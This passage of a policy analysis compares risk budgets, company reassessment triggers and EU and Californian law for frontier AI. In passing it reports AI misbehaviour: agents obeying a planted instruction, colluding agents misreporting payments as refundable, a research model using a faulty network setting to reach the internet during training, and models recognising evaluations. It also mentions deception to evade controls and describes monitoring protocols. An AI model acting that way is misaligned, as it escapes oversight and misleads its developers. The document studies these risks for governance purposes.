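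These ratings are probabilities that a hidden variable is above zero, so their sum, 1.02 here, doesn't measure an amount of harm. To compare them with a harm budget, a developer would have to establish how much harm each rating represents, which is the hard part of the problem. The theorems assume this calibration has succeeded.

The chance of exceeding a budget does accumulate over time. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance that any of the three components goes over budget during the next 1,000 interactions. Dividing this equally, as one of the theorems allows, gives each component a chance of

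$$\frac{0.01}{3 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{1}{300{,}000}$$

per interaction. The errors in CENTRY's probability estimates would also have to be below 1 in 300,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher failure rate would take about 900,000 independent trials without a failure. The 1% also covers only one stretch of 1,000 interactions, so over ten such stretches the chance could reach 10%.

Interactions between components weaken the guarantee further. A dataset about viruses might be fairly harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one. Banerjee and Raju allow for this with an error term *ε*, which raises the guaranteed limit on total risk to *B* + *ε*, but they don't say how to find *ε*. If interactions could add 5 to the total in the earlier example, the developer could rely only on a limit of 12, although the budgets add up to 7.

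CENTRY's closest equivalent to a cumulative dose is a measure called "excess-risk-time". At each step, it squares the amount by which each rating exceeds its threshold and adds the result to a total. An excess of 0.6 for one step therefore counts the same as an excess of 0.3 for four steps. Time spent below the threshold adds nothing, whereas a radiation record includes every measured dose, even those well within the limit. The measure also starts only when CENTRY detects the problem, so it misses anything earlier.

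### The Irreversibility Budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a risk budget for organisations whose AI agents can spend money, delete data or disclose information. Each action reduces the budget by the loss that would remain after every available refund, repair or cancellation. A cancelled draft order might use none of the budget, while a signed long-term contract could use an amount equal to most of the contract's value.

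The remaining loss is uncertain, so the system charges a high percentile of it. The paper's simulation uses the 95th percentile, so the actual loss should exceed the charge only 5% of the time. The agent, the workflow it belongs to and the organisation that owns it each have a budget for a set period. Before an agent acts, the system reserves the charge against all three budgets, and it blocks the action if any of them would go over. Cancelling an action returns its charge, and the budgets refill for the next period.

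The main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. It recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the loss after recovery is 52% of the order's value.

Suppose a price alert prompts every agent to order $40,000 of goods at once. Each order carries a charge of 0.52 × $40,000, or $20,800. Twelve orders use $249,600 of the budget, and the system refuses the 13th because it would bring the total to $270,400. The average total loss on the twelve orders is $120,000, less than the amount charged, because the charges are deliberately set above the average loss. If all 50 orders had gone through, each would have been within its agent's own limit, but the average total loss would have been $500,000, twice what the company will tolerate.

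Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a similar rush 300 times, with orders of varying sizes. With only individual limits, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, they averaged 48 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about 48% of it, the same share as in the twelve-order example. But only 14% of the orders in the rush went through, and ordinary orders placed afterwards had to wait for the budget to refill.

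This result depends on correct charges. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable.

Shared causes are a harder problem because they can make every charge too low at once. If the event behind the rush also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, the twelve orders would lose $360,000 on average, and the ledger would still show them as within budget. In the simulation, such a shock led to excessive losses in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system detected the rush almost immediately.

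There is good evidence that agents act together in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of agents from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a single malicious instruction planted in shared material led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. These records support the assumption about shared causes, but they don't test the charges, which the researchers constructed for the simulation.

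A worse flaw for hazardous capabilities is that charging the 95th percentile of each action's loss ignores any harm with less than a 5% chance of happening. If an action has a 4% chance of causing a $1 million loss and otherwise causes none, the 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so it uses none of the budget. A hundred such actions would also use none, although their expected loss is $4 million. The chance of severe harm from any one answer is usually far below 4%, so this method would charge nothing for the events that matter most.

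Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that percentiles can understate combined risk. They mention expected shortfall as an alternative, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. It would charge $800,000 for the same action, which is much more sensible.

### How the limits compare

| | Radiation limits | CENTRY | Irreversibility Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Dose received | Estimated current risk from data, hardware and models | Loss left after recovery |
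| Who sets the limit | National regulators, with advice from the ICRP | The organisation responsible for the AI system | A budget authority, such as the business that owns the agents |
| Interactions | None, because doses simply add | An error term of unknown size | Higher charges for actions with a shared cause, if the system detects it |
| When allowance returns | Every five years, though the record remains | When estimated risk falls | When the period ends or someone cancels an action |

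The second row matters more for hazardous capabilities than for purchasing. A company that sets its own purchasing limit has good reason to choose carefully because it pays for the losses. But if an AI company's model helps someone make a weapon, most of the losses fall on other people, so the company has an incentive to set the limit too high. Both AI proposals explain how to stay within a limit but give little help in choosing one.

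Neither proposal solves the problem of individually harmless answers that combine into a hazard. Unlike privacy budgets, which have composition rules, the Irreversibility Budget requires a risk value for each action, and that value would be about zero for each such answer.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Suppose a model helps someone write a clear method for making a dangerous virus, and that person publishes it. Nobody can withdraw the method once others have copied it, so the charge should be the full expected loss. The Irreversibility Budget can represent that charge, but it is less obvious what should happen when the budget refills.

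The answer depends on how many years of future risk the developer counts against the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measure the remaining loss over a "configured horizon", which leaves the choice of horizon to whoever runs the system. Suppose that, according to the uplift model, each publication of this kind adds 0.01 expected attacks a year for 20 years, after which the method is obsolete, and that the developer's budget is 0.02 expected attacks a year.

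If a publication counts against the budget only in the year it appears, the budget allows two publications a year. After ten years, the 20 publications in circulation add 0.2 expected attacks a year. That is ten times the annual budget, even though the recorded risk never exceeded it.

If the risk counted against the budget covers all 20 years, each publication counts as 0.2 attacks, and the system refuses even the first. Raising the annual budget to 0.2 would permit one publication a year. The number of methods in circulation would then grow to 20 and stay there as old ones became obsolete, and the added risk would level off at the budgeted 0.2 attacks a year.

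A refillable budget can account for knowledge that can't be taken back, provided that each charge includes all the future harm and the knowledge eventually stops being dangerous. If the knowledge stays dangerous indefinitely, the expected number of attacks from a single publication has no upper limit, so no finite charge is large enough.

Even with a 20-year life, the charge has to be right on the day of publication. If researchers discover five years later that the method is ten times as dangerous as they thought, the budget will have refilled four or five times and the old charge will no longer affect it.

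A better approach would keep each publication on the account for as long as it remains dangerous. Each would use 0.01 of the original 0.02 budget every year, so the budget would fit two at a time. The developer could revise an entry as new evidence arrived, much as CENTRY updates its estimates. That part of the budget would be freed only when the method stopped giving attackers anything new, as happened with the Log4Shell flaw once every scanner could detect it.

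CENTRY couldn't do this by itself because it tracks the risk of the AI system, not of what the system has already released. In the medication example, the data rating falls to 0.02 once the assistant uses better sources, but the doctor still has the earlier answer. A developer could likewise fix or withdraw a model, bringing its rating close to zero, while a method the model had helped write was still circulating.

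A lasting account of this kind would resemble a radiation record, except that repeated disclosures would not add up as doses do, because publishing the same method twice adds little to the danger. The account would therefore need to list the distinct pieces of knowledge a model had disclosed rather than count the disclosures. It would also need a way to revise old entries when a new fragment made the knowledge in them more useful.

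Not every budget should be permanent, because a lifetime allowance for small, recoverable losses would eventually shut down a useful service just for running a long time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried a single fixed limit across three periods, set at 1.5 times the usual tolerance, and found that it either stopped work or made no difference. Refilling the budget every period instead let through 72% of a campaign spread across the three periods.

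A developer could use separate accounts, with one that refills for losses it can recover from and one that does not refill for dangerous knowledge that is already public. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design allows this, because a charge can have several parts when losses have no common unit. They did not test such charges.

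## What triggers a new assessment under company policies and laws?

AI companies and lawmakers use reassessment triggers rather than running budgets like CENTRY or the Irreversibility Budget. These triggers are amounts of change, lengths of time or new findings that require a developer to assess a model again. Current triggers are based on computing power, months elapsed, gains in ability, and moves from one release stage to the next. None of them sets a number of exposure events, although the EU's code of practice allows a developer to choose one. A model could therefore go from a thousand users to a hundred million without the growth itself requiring a new assessment.

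### Accumulated change in the model

Two rules from 2024 came closest to a running total. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These improvements include fine-tuning (further training) and elicitation (using better prompts and tools to bring out more of a model's ability). Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new evaluation after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

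Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Developers measure the increase from the last assessment, so small upgrades accumulate. Three upgrades that each raise effective compute 1.6-fold raise it 4.1-fold together, so the third would have triggered an assessment at Anthropic. A fourth upgrade of the same size would have triggered one under Google DeepMind's sixfold rule.

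Anthropic uses ninefold growth in effective compute in a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and a fourfold rise would take 3.8 months. The compute trigger therefore mattered most if progress accelerated, when a fixed interval is least adequate.

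The interval was originally three months. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company had found that the shorter interval led it to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This concern is reasonable, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find, but a longer interval also leaves more time for an unnoticed change to do harm.

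A developer that tests only occasionally needs a safety margin to cover the time between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model would not reach a dangerous ability even if its scale increased sixfold. Since a new assessment was due after every fourfold increase, this left a further margin of 1.5 times. But in a 2024 review, Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions about such a buffer.

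Neither company's current policy contains these multiples. AGORA's database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists that framework as defunct. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. After each later round of post-training, staff check whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If so, the company must do another full assessment if it believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

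This check still accounts for cumulative change, because it compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose a company treats a 25% gain on its benchmarks as material, and each update brings an 8% gain. No update would be material compared with the version just before it, but the third would be 26% better than the last fully assessed version and would therefore count. Google DeepMind gives no percentage, so deciding which gains are material requires judgment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that version 3.1 improves the framework but still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

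Google DeepMind now maintains its safety margin with alert thresholds, which are meant to warn staff if a model might reach a critical level of ability before its next full assessment. If rapid progress makes the margin inadequate, the company may test more often or change the thresholds.

The framework lets the company skip a full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. Google DeepMind also considers a deployment's scope and the history of related incidents when deciding whether the deployment is acceptable. But its list of reasons for a new capability assessment does not include a later increase in scope.

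### Elapsed time and total risk

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2024 rule with a regular report on the whole company. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. Any model that the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

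The first of these reports described itself as an assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole, including every model. This is the right scope for accumulated risk, because ten models that each look safe could together pose a serious risk. But the reports rate risk with verbal labels, such as "very low", which can't be added together.

A report can also be out of date, because it describes the company as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If a safeguard changed the day after that date, the change might not have to appear until the next report, almost seven months later.

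Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed. These triggers matter because models change quickly. The February report treated Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model, but an early version of Mythos Preview was in internal use by the end of that month.

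The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If Anthropic took two months to decide that an internal model was riskier than its predecessors, it would still have 30 days to publish.

Both triggers also depend on a model being more capable or more dangerous, so neither applies when a safeguard turns out to be missing from an existing model. Under the current wording, Anthropic could leave a discovery like the one that led it to revise its February rating until the next regular report. That report would have to discuss it, because Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its protections, including temporary ones.

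The policy includes a plan for much better records. Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development activities. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. The plan is one of the policy's measures for AI that can automate research, and it covers development but not customers' conversations. The logs could supply much of the exposure record for training, testing and internal use, but the policy doesn't require a new assessment when logged exposure reaches a particular total.

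Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why triggers based on ability are hard to write. In February the company rated the risk from automated research as very low, partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. It also acknowledged that its tests were saturating, meaning models were scoring too near the top for it to measure further progress. It redefined the threshold in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

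The definition also determines when outsiders must review a Risk Report. Review is mandatory only if the report covers a model over this threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticise this narrow condition in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, writing that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". Since their analysis, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of its management, the power to request an outside review. This is an improvement, but it is weaker than requiring a review every time.

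Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy fairly positively. They value the reports' coverage of internal models and their explanations of why Anthropic decided to proceed, which no other frontier company was publishing in a structured way. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or stop work.

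Removing the implied commitment to pause reduces that incentive, but it also means the triggers have less effect. Even if a new assessment found that the risk was unacceptably high across the industry, Anthropic could proceed if it explained why. Under its policy, Anthropic may still choose to pause, and it is still committed to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong protections.

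### Stages and new evidence at OpenAI

OpenAI ties its main reviews to a model's moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. According to its November account of these stages, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain the model during research. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse by a much larger group of people.

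A model's exposure changes substantially at the second stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the account, OpenAI's training environments have no live internet connection, but employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems. A stage review is therefore a response to a new kind of exposure and doesn't measure the amount. Once a model has passed the review for external deployment, it stays in the same stage whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

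OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides which safeguards a model needs. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

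New evidence can trigger these requirements between stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that new data could reopen an existing assessment, and this happened with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after several days of evaluations and expert advice, the company concluded it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Acting when a dangerous ability can't be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it seems the better rule when tests may underestimate a model's abilities.

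The finding also changed which exposure events OpenAI monitored. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in training or evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after 7 August the requirement covered all use of Astra with tools. If monitoring raises an alert about a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reassessment can make later records more complete, but it can't recover events from before the monitoring began.

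Some dangerous events happen while a model stays in the same stage of development. On 20 September, a research model that was still in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. A review before internal deployment would have come too late. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add checkpoints during the research stage, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

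OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The existing levels were still in use in November. According to release documents quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. The documents also report that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, which weakens any trigger based on test results.

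### Training compute in European and Californian law

In the EU's AI Act, "cumulative" refers to the total computation used to train a model. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once this total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to the act's recitals, the total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

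California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and explicitly counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is below the threshold. If the developer later adds 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the model becomes a frontier model. The developer must then publish a transparency report when it deploys that version, and again when it deploys a substantially modified one.

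These totals measure the computation used to make a model, so they are at best a rough guide to its abilities, and they don't measure how many people use it. They also trigger an assessment only once per model. After a model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SB 53 has no further threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> that would require a new assessment.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with this rule and the EU's code.

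### Updating reports after release

The EU's rules for reassessing a released model are mainly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The framework's examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a serious incident, and a change in how the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk.

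The last example is the closest thing to an exposure trigger in any of these company policies. Unlike Anthropic's triggers between reports, it also covers changes unrelated to a model's abilities. But OpenAI decides what counts as a material increase in risk, and it sets no threshold for the number of users or conversations.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. The exception for unchanged capabilities is a weak point because a model with the same abilities and a hundred times as many users could go without an update, and OpenAI would then have to notice the increased risk some other way.

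This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view of testing. The company treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better tools and methods can reveal more of its abilities. An unchanged model may therefore become more dangerous as people learn to use it.

Full assessments are expensive, so the code also provides for lighter ones at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It suggests that developers define these by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the tools and systems the model can reach. User access and the compute used to run a model are both partial measures of exposure, so a developer could commit to a new evaluation at every tenfold increase in users and stay within the code. OpenAI's examples of triggers are instead the release of an updated model and any reason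 to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

### Why incident reports don't measure exposure

Incident-reporting laws require developers to record some harms and near misses, but not ordinary use in which nothing went wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. One category covers a near miss in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit this category to count as a critical safety incident.

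A count of incidents also doesn't show how many agent runs produced them. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Eighty incidents in 10,000 agent runs would be a far higher rate than 80 in 100 million. The count can also rise because a company improves its monitoring, and a company that keeps few records may have little to report.

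Harms can accumulate without meeting the legal definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI closely follows SB 53 in counting a risk as severe if a model might materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. If a model helped 60 people carry out separate poisonings that each killed one person, no incident would come near that level. All 60 deaths would count toward an annual limit on expected harm, such as the threshold *T* in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

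### One model under three rules

The table shows how much these triggers can differ by applying Anthropic's 2024 rule, SB 53's count of compute, and the Risk Report schedule to a hypothetical model and its developer. The developer completes a full assessment on 1 January, having used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the model so far. The model's abilities never significantly exceed those of models the company has already analysed publicly.

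| Date | Event | Rule that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Developer completes a full assessment | – |
| 1 February | Model goes on sale and gains 10,000 users | – |
| 1 March | Company publishes a Risk Report | – |
| 15 May | Developer releases a version with extra training, for a total of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 1.5 times the effective compute | SB 53: transparency report |
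| 1 July | Six months of improvements have accumulated | 2024 rule: comprehensive assessment |
| 1 August | Model reaches 20 million users | None |
| 1 September | Six months have passed since the last Risk Report | Risk Report schedule: new report |

The three rules require action on 15 May, 1 July and 1 September, and each requires something different: a transparency report for a new release, a comprehensive assessment, or a report on the whole company. The largest change in exposure, a 2,000-fold increase in users, triggers none of them. The September report would cover the model after that growth, but it would be due then regardless of the growth. OpenAI's rule about changes in use could apply in August if the company judged that the extra users had materially increased the risk.

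A trigger based on exposure would be easy to add, and there is a good statistical reason to add one. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in the first million, but a billion should include about 100 cases. If the developer reassessed the model at every tenfold increase after the first million, it would need only three more assessments by a billion, and each could examine failures too rare to have appeared before. The developer would have to keep a separate count of conversations without working safeguards and reassess after far fewer of them.
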